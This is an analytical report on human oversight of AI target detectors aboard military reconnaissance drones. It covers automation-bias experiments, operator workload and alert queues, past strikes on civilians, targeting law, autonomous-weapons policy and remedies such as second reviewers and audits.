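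Reserving some of the operator's time for checking background pictures is harder to justify by results. If the aircraft also sent these pictures, there would be about 2,000 an hour. In five minutes of each hour, at five seconds a picture, an operator could look at 60 of them, or about 3 per cent. At the high threshold the system misses 1.6 real objects an hour, so even an operator who recognised every vehicle would find a missed one only about once in 20 hours. These random checks could be used to measure, slowly, how much the detector misses, but to find a particular launcher the operator would have to choose the pictures using other information.

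Interviews with pilots offer some support for leaving operators time to look around. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) asked nine pilots of medium and large drones to describe an occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight. In three of the nine cases, the pilot was responding to an aircraft fault that the system had not yet reported. The pilots were asked to recall interventions, so the figure does not show how often they happen. All nine pilots also worked in crews that shared the work. A lone operator of eight aircraft who spends most of the hour answering alerts would have much less chance to notice that something was wrong.

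## Whether commanders and crews trust the alerts or the operator

Once aircraft raise alerts by themselves, the operator may come to rely on the system more than on their own search. The commander, the analysts and the artillery may also come to trust the alerts over the operator. The second change is probably more likely if each alert appears on the commander's and operator's screens at the same time, because the operator's judgement then arrives after the alert and looks like a correction.

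### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is what a person expects of a system. Reliance, in the broad sense used here, is what the person does with its output, including complying with alerts. An operator can distrust the alerts and still accept them because there is no time to check.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in current conditions. In the illustrative search, 9 per cent of alerts are real at the low threshold and 44 per cent at the high one. An operator who expects 9 per cent of alerts to be real has calibrated trust at the low threshold, but will trust the alerts too little if someone raises the threshold and the operator's expectation stays the same.

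*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a US Army study by Wilson, Long and colleagues, defines "misuse" as relying on automation too much and "disuse" as rejecting it without good reason. Its example of disuse is Army crews who land the Shadow drone manually, with a complicated checklist, although the drone's automatic landing is highly reliable.

Automation bias is a form of misuse and leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong alert, for example by confirming a farm truck as a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came, for example by closing a snapshot that shows a launcher the detector missed. Omissions are harder to study because nothing marks the moment when the operator should have acted.

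### What makes people rely on an aid

All 22 participants in Wilson and colleagues' study were qualified Army drone operators, which is rare in this research. Each spent an hour in a simulator looking for an important target in a crowded area. As a secondary task, they checked alerts about enemy armoured vehicles from a new identification aid. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half.

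Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that they believed the system over themselves when uncertain, but with only eleven people in each group, a difference on one question is weak evidence. The pandemic had kept the researchers from recruiting the 34 people they wanted.

Fatigue seemed to matter more. Most participants started after a working day of over twelve hours, and the most tired showed the largest gap in trust between the good aid and the poor one. The students studied by Wohleber and colleagues also agreed with their software less as they tired. Tired operators may therefore become more sensitive to a system's errors instead of accepting all its output, although dividing 22 people by fatigue leaves very few in each group.

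#### Advice about aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. For most pictures, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

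People changed their answers after AI advice 23 per cent of the time. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so when the task was harder, with more of the aircraft hidden or less time allowed. Telling them that the AI had been extensively tested added 1.7 points. People who had done well in practice changed their answers less often.

The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they don't show how often the advice misled people.

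In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Only about half of the trials included wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate from their model that cadets had an 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the public.

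The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show this. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to the score expected from guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart.

It made little difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The description of the adviser's testing mattered more. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the reassuring description nearly doubled its influence without making it more accurate. The researchers nevertheless see the difference as a sign of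 good calibration. If an army describes its detector as "extensively tested", crews could likewise give its alerts more weight, even over terrain where nobody has tested it.

#### When people can see for themselves

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues with 81 Australian trainee officers. The trainees watched short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels like those from recognition software. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

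Participants may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. The scenes were also fairly easy to judge. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report on the same research, limits the finding to straightforward situations in which people feel confident about what they see. A reconnaissance operator looking at a truck 54 pixels long under a tree has less reason to be confident, so a label would probably influence the operator more.

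#### Workload and silent failures

A busy operator has less time to check the system's suggestions. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had 28 people, five of them with experience in drone crews, search for tornado survivors with four or eight simulated drones. The system suggested routes, which participants could inspect first or accept unseen. Every three minutes, the suggestions switched between good and poor without notice. Participants checked and rejected suggestions less when they reported higher trust. They did worse in the missions with eight drones, but those missions also covered a larger area, so the number of drones may not be the only cause.

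More automation does not necessarily free up attention. Lin's *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (2017) found that when people controlled several simulated drones, the level of automation changed how much they relied on the automation but not how hard they felt they were working.

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues came closer to testing omission in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Their 28 participants, from a university and the surrounding area, played analysts who identified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. When there were many ships, the pilot's collision-avoidance software occasionally found no safe route, and the aircraft flew on towards an armed enemy ship without any warning. Some participants did not take over, and their aircraft were damaged. An operator who assumes that a valley is empty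 because the detector has raised no alert could make the same kind of mistake.

#### Confidence figures and written summaries

A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 objects marked "80 per cent" are identified correctly. If two aircraft share the same errors, the screen may show 80 per cent when the real chance is 17 per cent, and an operator who trusts that figure will be overconfident, however carefully they read it.

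A fluent summary could hide even more. Suppose a detector reports "heavy vehicle, 0.7" and a language model turns this into "A rocket launcher has taken up position beside the bridge". The sentence omits the figure and adds a vehicle type and an intention that no sensor reported. It also reads as if an analyst wrote it after studying the evidence. The experiments described here used labels, suggested routes and brief advice, so they cannot show how much a fluent summary would increase trust.

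### A disagreement over one truck

Suppose aircraft 3 reports a weapon carrier beside the bridge at 10:07:24, and the alert appears on the operator's and the commander's screens together. The operator is busy for 30 seconds, then studies the snapshot for another 30 and sees a farm truck loaded with pipes. During that minute, the commander has only the alert to go on, and may already have stopped the convoy or warned the artillery.

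Whether the commander should believe the alert or the operator depends on the evidence behind the alert. Suppose that, from snapshots like this one, the operator recognises 90 per cent of ordinary vehicles but mistakes 30 per cent of real launchers for something harmless. If the operator reports a farm truck, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher fall to a third of what they were, provided the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

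| Evidence behind the alert (illustrative) | Chance of a launcher before the operator looks | Chance after the operator reports a farm truck |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | 17% | 6% |
| Two aircraft with independent errors | 80% | 57% |

If only one aircraft reports a launcher and the operator disagrees, the commander should mostly believe the operator. A launcher is still slightly more likely than not if two aircraft report it independently, even when the operator disagrees. The commander cannot tell these cases apart if both alerts appear as the same red symbol.

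No experiment was found in which a commander has to choose between an operator and a system that disagree about the same object. The closest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real targeting aid. The study consisted of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed.

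This suggests a commander might be more inclined to trust the operator. But the study compared groups who received information from different sources, so nobody had to choose between conflicting reports. An intelligence officer may also be trusted more than a junior soldier who has looked at one snapshot for half a minute.

#### Rank, time, records and blame

Rank could make it harder for the operator to contradict an alert. If the commander has already reported a weapon carrier to headquarters, a corporal who says it is a farm truck is contradicting a superior as well as a machine. Some operators would soften the report to "possibly a farm truck", which makes the system's firm label look stronger. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine and commanders' attitudes determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or a source of delay. It also describes a case in which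 software removes the alternatives and passes on only its best answer. With such software, the commander at the bridge would never learn that "farm vehicle" had been a close second.

The best way to settle the matter is to look again, but there may not be time. At an illustrative speed of 20 metres per second, an aircraft 2 kilometres away needs 100 seconds to reach the truck. The commander can wait for a view from the other side if the convoy is an hour from the bridge, but not if it is one minute away. In that case the commander has to act on what is already on the screen, and stopping the convoy is the safer choice even if the operator is probably right. The same reasoning does not extend to firing at the truck, because a mistake could kill a farmer.

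Logging every alert the operator overrides may be a sensible safeguard, but it can also push operators to accept alerts. In the illustrative search, a perfect operator would reject about 56 per cent of alerts at the high threshold and 91 per cent at the low threshold. A supervisor who saw only these percentages might conclude that the operator was stubborn. If the log leaves out the false alerts that the operator accepted, accepting alerts also looks safer than it is.

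Fear of blame can lead an operator either to ignore alerts or to confirm them. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would favour ignoring a doubtful alert. But when a log records who rejected an alert and when, rejecting it becomes an action too. Accepting the alert lets the operator share the blame with the machine, which Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering". An operator who expects punishment for one missed launcher but not for ten false reports has good reason to confirm almost everything.

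Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can also cause errors, even when no individual is biased, if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### When people reject a good system

Siding with the human over an automated system can be a mistake, despite the warnings about automation bias. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

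In Agbeyibor and colleagues' experiment, participants whose automated pilot had failed trusted it less afterwards. They would still let it fly in open areas but not close to enemy ships, which seems reasonable given where it had failed.

Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied what happens when two machines give conflicting information. Of the 33 participants, most were in their twenties and 27 had no military experience. They watched simulated journeys by a ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. In some scenes, the drone's picture showed a truck or fallen logs across the path, while the ground vehicle's camera showed a clear path. The vehicle then stopped and asked whether to continue or hand over control.

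Participants took over in 31.8 per cent of scenes where the drone's view conflicted with the ground vehicle's, compared with 7.6 per cent when both views showed a clear path. The path was clear in both cases, so the conflict led to many unnecessary interventions. Participants rated the drone's information at 3.2 out of 7 for reliability and the ground vehicle's at 5.7. Some wrote that they had become warier after the drone's first error. Even so, only three said they would have preferred to do without its view.

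Kahn and colleagues report much stronger resistance, with cadets and the public both rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the analysis seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe the trials as ones where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and about 44 per cent of pictures came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The analysis includes 516.

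Deferring to a system is rational when the system is more accurate. The table assumes that the operator and the system make independent errors about whether a vehicle is a launcher.

| Terrain (illustrative) | Operator's accuracy | System's accuracy | When they disagree, the operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fields | 90% | 95% | 32% of the time |
| Woodland | 80% | 60% | 73% of the time |

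If the search covers equal numbers of vehicles in each kind of terrain, the operator is right 85 per cent of the time overall and the system 77.5 per cent. A commander who knew only these averages would always side with the operator, and would be wrong about two-thirds of the time when the operator and the system disagreed about a vehicle in an open field.

### Remedies

#### Showing the sources

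The Israeli experiments offer the best evidence in favor of explaining a system's recommendations. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation and less aversion to the system. However, greater willingness to approve a strike is an improvement only if the information is right. Kahn and colleagues also warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

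The commander's screen could show the same short source label as the operator's map, including the time of the last sighting. Several participants in Andersson and Othman's study were confused about when the drone had taken its picture, and one asked for the time difference to be shown on the screen. A commander comparing the alert with the operator's report needs the same information, because a launcher may have left and a farm truck arrived between the two.

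#### Reporting accuracy by condition

A commander deciding whether to trust the operator or the system needs separate accuracy figures for fields and woods, summer and snow, and day and night. The cadets' response to a description of testing suggests that military users will take such information into account, but most forces would need many checked sightings to produce reliable figures. If the detector has identified eight of ten launchers correctly in snow, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent. The display should therefore show the number of cases along with the percentage, or state that nobody has tested the detector in snow.

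#### Training with faulty alerts

Operators who have only seen a system work have no experience of how it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Training can include false alerts, wrong labels and, just as importantly, launchers that trigger no alert.

If half of the labels in training are wrong, operators may learn to ignore a detector that is right far more often in the field. The trainee officers in Dobos and colleagues' study may have dismissed their labels after only a warning. Training would work better if it showed operators where the detector fails, such as under nets or in deep shade, and let them practise relying on it elsewhere. Commanders should take part, because they also need to learn what a false alert looks like when an operator contradicts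 it.

#### Recording the operator's judgement first

Operators could commit to an answer before seeing the system's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the West Point cadets did this, which made it possible to measure how far the advice changed their minds. Neither study compared this order with showing the advice first, so the results do not establish that answering first reduces bias.

A search also makes this harder, because the operator usually looks at a picture only after the system has flagged it. The display could hide the type and confidence until the operator has chosen "launcher", "other vehicle" or "cannot tell", but the operator would still know that the detector had found something. Mixing in one unflagged picture for every ten alerts would make that a little less certain, and at the high threshold it would take less than a minute of the operator's time each hour.

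The commander's screen needs a similar rule. Holding every alert until the operator has answered would prevent the commander from seeing the system's version first, but a truck at 36 kilometres an hour travels 600 metres in each minute of delay. Urgent alerts could instead appear at once, labelled "not yet checked", with the operator's answer added beside the system's in the same size of type. If the two disagree, both should stay visible until another look shows which was right, so that the log contains both reports and the outcome. After a few hundred such cases, the force would have its own figures for when to believe the operator or the system.

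## What the operator can still check, and what law and policy ask

An operator can correct the system only with some evidence that it is wrong. The table covers six kinds of error in the illustrative search, assuming every alert includes a snapshot and the time of the last sighting.

| Error | What would reveal it | Time needed (illustrative) | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert: a haystack reported as a truck | The snapshot | 30 seconds | Good |
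| Wrong identity: a farm truck reported as a launcher | The snapshot, or a view from the other side | 30 seconds, or about two minutes if an aircraft has to go back | Fair, but worse under trees or nets |
| Wrong position: a truck shown 200 metres from where it is | Landmarks in the snapshot, compared with the map | One or two minutes | Fair near a bridge, poor in a forest |
| Duplicate: one truck shown twice | The two snapshots side by side | One minute | Fair, if the operator suspects it |
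| Stale track: a truck that has since left | The time of the last sighting, then a new look | A glance to see that the track is old, about two minutes to find out whether the truck is still there | Good, if an aircraft is free |
| Miss: a launcher that raised no alert | Background pictures or stored video | Hours, if it ever comes to light | Very poor |

Wrong positions and duplicates are easy to overlook because their symbols look normal on the map. Two trucks merged into one symbol are even harder to notice, since the operator may have only one snapshot to open, and it may show only one truck.

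A miss gives the operator nothing to open at all. Suppose the system flags 80 per cent of real launchers, as at the high alert threshold, and the operator recognises 70 per cent of those from the snapshot. The share of launchers that the operator confirms is:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56 per cent

Even a perfect operator, who rejected every false alert, could confirm only 80 per cent of the launchers by checking alerts. The operator might still find a missed launcher by luck or hear about it from a patrol.

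### How long an alert waits

The times in the table start when the operator opens the alert. A simple queueing formula gives the average wait before that:

W = ρs / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average number of seconds the operator spends on each alert, and ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. When a new alert arrives, an average of ρ / (1 − ρ) others are waiting or in progress, and each takes an average of s seconds. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the time spent on each varies widely, and that one operator handles them in order and never drops any.

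If the operator is busy 73 per cent of the time and each check takes 30 seconds, an alert waits about 81 seconds (0.73 × 30 / 0.27). The table also shows how far a vehicle travels in that time at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Share of time busy (illustrative) | Average wait | Distance the vehicle travels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 330 metres |
| 73% | 81 seconds | 900 metres |
| 85% | 170 seconds | 1.9 kilometres |
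| 90% | 270 seconds | 3 kilometres |

Raising the operator's workload from 73 to 90 per cent adds less than a quarter to it but more than triples the wait. The 85 per cent row matches an operator who keeps all eight aircraft on task and checks alerts at the high threshold. At the low threshold, the queue would keep growing.

These waits are longer than the 33 seconds calculated earlier for aircraft that need help, because a waiting aircraft makes no new requests, while the detectors keep raising alerts. Waits also vary widely. When the operator is busy 73 per cent of the time, about a quarter of alerts get attention at once, but one in seven waits more than three minutes. If every check took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait would halve.

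Handling urgent alerts first greatly shortens their wait. Suppose the operator is busy 85 per cent of the time and launcher alerts make up a tenth of the work. If launcher alerts go first, they wait about 28 seconds instead of 170, and everything else waits just over three minutes. But the software determines which alerts are urgent, so a launcher it mislabels as a truck waits with the rest.

### Two strikes by crews who had live video

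Continuous video was not a reliable safeguard either. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew based in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for more than three hours. The crew mistook the passengers for insurgents preparing to attack American and Afghan troops nearby. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians.

Analysts in Florida had watched the same video and reported children. The crew doubted this, and by the time the warning reached the troops on the ground, it had changed from children to "adolescents". Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US command in Afghanistan, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew. He also found that command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

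On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they expected a car bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. They then launched a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said added that someone would have had to be looking for the child to notice.

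In both cases the pictures contained a warning, but people interpreted them to fit what they already believed. An alert marked "launcher, 80%" could create a similar expectation before the operator sees the image. A detector that identifies only vehicles would report three vehicles and leave out any children present.

The investigations cover strikes that went wrong, so they cannot show how often watching video prevented such a strike. But they show that more video would not be enough for an operator of eight aircraft, because these strikes went wrong even though the crews had hours to watch and far fewer distractions.

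### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the treaty, but many states regard the duty as binding on everyone. The US military's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

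The duty is the same whether the information comes from a scout, a video feed or an alert. What is feasible depends on the situation. If the alert is for a launcher parked by the bridge and an aircraft can look again in 100 seconds, a commander would find it hard to argue that a second look was not feasible. If the launcher is about to fire on a village, the commander may have to decide on less information.

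When the UK ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that commanders have to decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". A snapshot is reasonably available if the operator can fetch it from the aircraft in a second, but not if the aircraft has already overwritten it. So engineers who save storage space can reduce what the law requires of a commander years later, which seems the wrong way round. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, and some lawyers take this to cover how a force sets up its intelligence systems as well as the final decision to fire.

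### Why most weapons rules leave out reconnaissance software

#### The United States

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against an adapting enemy, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that staff can audit.

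The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the eight search aircraft. If an army put the same detector in a missile that chose its own targets, the army would have to meet all these requirements and also get approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon whose operator selects each target is exempt from that senior review, even if the operator makes the choice based on an alert.

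The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, apply to AI across the department, including reconnaissance software. They require defined uses, testing within those uses, and people who remain responsible. But they are much less specific than the requirements for weapons.

The directive is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The early September deadline, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, has passed, and the latest public version appears to be the January 2023 text.

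Critics of the revision disagree about what is wrong with it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked for safeguards if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says the main gap is in the definitions, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

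Congress may settle some of this in the defence bill for 2027. A Senate committee's draft includes rules on human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility", while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS noted that the Senate draft does not define what human judgement would look like in practice. Operators might therefore comply whether they approve a launcher after five seconds or study it from two sides first.

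#### The United Kingdom and NATO

British policy is broader because Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout British defence, so it would apply to the detector on an unarmed aircraft. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The ministry's wider policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control" and allows the form of human involvement to vary with the context. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

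None of these phrases sets a maximum number of aircraft or a minimum time for each check. They are therefore flexible enough to cover both a logistics program and a targeting aid, but a force could give one operator eight or eighty aircraft and still call the oversight appropriate.

#### The Geneva talks

International rules may come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has been drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention.

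An earlier draft listed only "select and engage". Whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues at a 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covers the talks for a disarmament campaign. Adding it narrows the definition, since a system must then identify, select and engage targets. Software that only identifies targets falls outside both versions.

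The word "combination" could still bring some reconnaissance networks under the definition. If alerts went straight to a gun that fired without approval, the aircraft, software and gun might together count as one autonomous weapon, even if the army had built the aircraft for reconnaissance. In September 2026 the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. But if a person has to approve each shot, the network probably falls outside the definition, however quickly that person approves it.

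The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's later remarks to delegates, recorded in another United Nations transcript. On 21 November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law covers the technology. A campaign group counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

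The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The decision changes nothing yet for the eight search aircraft, and even a binding treaty might not cover them.

Much of the draft would nevertheless suit reconnaissance software. Its provisions include realistic tests, training in what the system cannot do, understandable displays and measures against automation bias. An army could adopt these for its alerts without waiting for a treaty.

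The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. An old reconnaissance alert could mislead a commander in the same way. A track correctly labelled "bus with soldiers" at 10:07 would be out of date if the soldiers got off at 10:15.

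### Who is responsible for a wrong strike

Suppose the detector labels the farm truck by the bridge as a launcher, the busy operator confirms it, and the commander orders the artillery to fire. The GGE on LAWS draft contains the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and few governments would disagree. It is harder to decide how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

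The commander decided on the attack, so the duty to verify the target falls on the commander first. The operator is responsible for reporting honestly what the picture shows, including any doubt. Months earlier, others accepted a detector that nobody had tested in woodland and gave one person eight aircraft. The draft extends accountability over a weapon's whole life cycle, which would include decisions like these, but the search aircraft are not weapons. In any case, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes the state responsible for what its armed forces do.

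Criminal responsibility is much narrower. War crimes generally require intent, and a reasonable mistake is not a war crime. If the operator reasonably trusted the detector and the commander reasonably trusted the operator, there may be no crime even though a farmer is dead. After the Uruzgan strike, the US commander in Afghanistan reprimanded six officers. After the Kabul strike, Said's investigation found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

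Onboard processing could make responsibility harder to trace, because each person sees a smaller part of the evidence. An investigator would need the picture the operator saw, the software version, the threshold in force and the time each person opened the alert. Without these records, the operator is likely to take most of the blame, since "confirmed by operator" may be the only log entry with a name on it.

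### Whether a veto amounts to control

Supporters of supervision by exception, in which the system acts unless a person stops it, can point out that the operator makes the important decisions in advance. The operator draws the search area, sets the no-fly zones, chooses the types of object to look for and can recall the aircraft. On this view, approving each turn the aircraft makes adds little. Turkey took a similar view of weapons in September 2026, when its delegate told the expert group that references to human control should not mean constant direct control in every phase, according to the United Nations transcript.

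The expert group's draft also relies heavily on limits set beforehand, such as the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. US policy accepts supervision by exception even for some weapons. The Department of Defense exempts certain systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could lead to deaths. Requiring approval for everything can also overwhelm the operator and make agreement a habit.

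Opponents reply that a veto is worthless if nobody has time to use it. In the illustrative search, an aircraft might turn for a second look unless the operator objects within 20 seconds. By the same queueing calculation, if the operator is busy 73 per cent of the time, the 20 seconds would run out on 61 per cent of these proposals before the operator had opened them. In the log, these would appear as proposals the operator did not object to. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq had about 15 seconds to use their veto.

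Requiring approval is formally a stronger control than a veto, and it removes the deadline, but the operator is still under pressure to work quickly. An operator with ten alerts waiting can clear them in under a minute by reading the labels and agreeing, without checking whether the labels are correct.

Supervision by exception gives the operator real control when mistakes are minor and reversible. If aircraft 3 turns needlessly, the search loses a few minutes and the operator can send it back. This kind of supervision is not enough for artillery, because nobody can recall a shell. Requiring a person to approve artillery fire is useful only if that person has time to examine the evidence and can refuse without being punished. An army can test whether approval works by inserting known false alerts into exercises and counting how many of them the operators stop under realistic pressure. If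 they stop almost none, the approval step provides almost no control.

### Ways to keep oversight effective

#### Random review of pictures that raised no alert

To look for misses, a reviewer can draw pictures at random from those in which the detector found nothing. If 1 per cent of these pictures contained a missed vehicle, the chance of drawing 300 without finding one would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 per cent

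If a reviewer checks a random sample of 300 unflagged pictures and finds no vehicles, the share of unflagged pictures that contain a missed vehicle is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every vehicle. If the reviewer spots only 70 per cent of them, the upper limit rises to about 1.4 per cent. The check takes 25 minutes at five seconds per picture.

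The result is weaker evidence than it seems because vehicles of interest are rare. The eight aircraft produce about 2,000 background pictures an hour, and in the illustrative search only eight objects an hour matter. If the detector missed all eight, 0.4 per cent of the pictures would contain a missed vehicle. A sample of 300 would include none of those pictures 30 per cent of the time, and the detector would pass the audit despite having found nothing. Reviewers would need to check about 750 pictures to catch such a failure with 95 per cent confidence.

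An army can learn more about its detector by testing it on vehicles whose positions it already knows. Suppose it parks 50 of its own trucks around the search area, some under nets, and the aircraft report 40. The true detection rate for such trucks is then probably between 67 and 89 per cent. The rate for enemy vehicles could be lower, because the enemy may hide them better. But the test measures the share of vehicles missed, which the commander wants to know and which random review of mostly empty pictures doesn't measure. Random review is still useful for noticing kinds of object that nobody thought to test.

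#### Limits on aircraft per person

A fixed limit on the number of aircraft is simple to enforce but doesn't account for how much work each one creates. In the illustrative search, keeping one aircraft on task takes about 9 per cent of the operator's time. Checking its alerts takes another 1.5 per cent at the high threshold and 9 per cent at the low one. To keep their workload under 70 per cent of their time, an operator could supervise six aircraft at the high threshold but only three at the low one.

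Reducing the load shortens delays more than proportionally. If two operators take four aircraft each at the high threshold, each is busy a little over 42 per cent of the time, and the average wait for an alert drops from 170 seconds to about 22. The vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour then travels about 250 metres instead of 1.9 kilometres before someone looks at it.

A force could get around a workload limit by raising the alert threshold, so the rule should also set a minimum share of known vehicles that the system must find.

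#### A second reviewer before a strike

Even after a person has confirmed an alert, it can be quite likely to be wrong. Take a launcher alert from one aircraft, which has a 17 per cent chance of being right. The operator in the example identifies 70 per cent of real launchers as launchers, but also 10 per cent of ordinary vehicles. If the operator confirms the alert, the odds rise sevenfold:

20/99 × 7 = 1.4, or a 59 per cent chance of a launcher

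If the commander fires, there is still a 41 per cent chance of hitting an ordinary vehicle, even with a human in the loop. If a second, equally good reviewer independently confirms the target, the chance that it is a launcher rises from 59 to 91 per cent. However, two reviewers would both confirm only 49 of every 100 real launchers, compared with 70 for one. Missing more launchers is usually acceptable when a strike could kill a farmer, and the force can keep watching the doubtful cases.

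The gain disappears if the second reviewer simply agrees with the first. In the Uruzgan strike, the second reviewers, analysts in Florida, were right about the children, but their warning was weakened as it was relayed to the troops. A second reviewer should see the picture without the system's label or the operator's answer, preferably from another angle, and the commander should receive any objection in the reviewer's own words. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended having someone in the room whose job is to question the team's conclusions.

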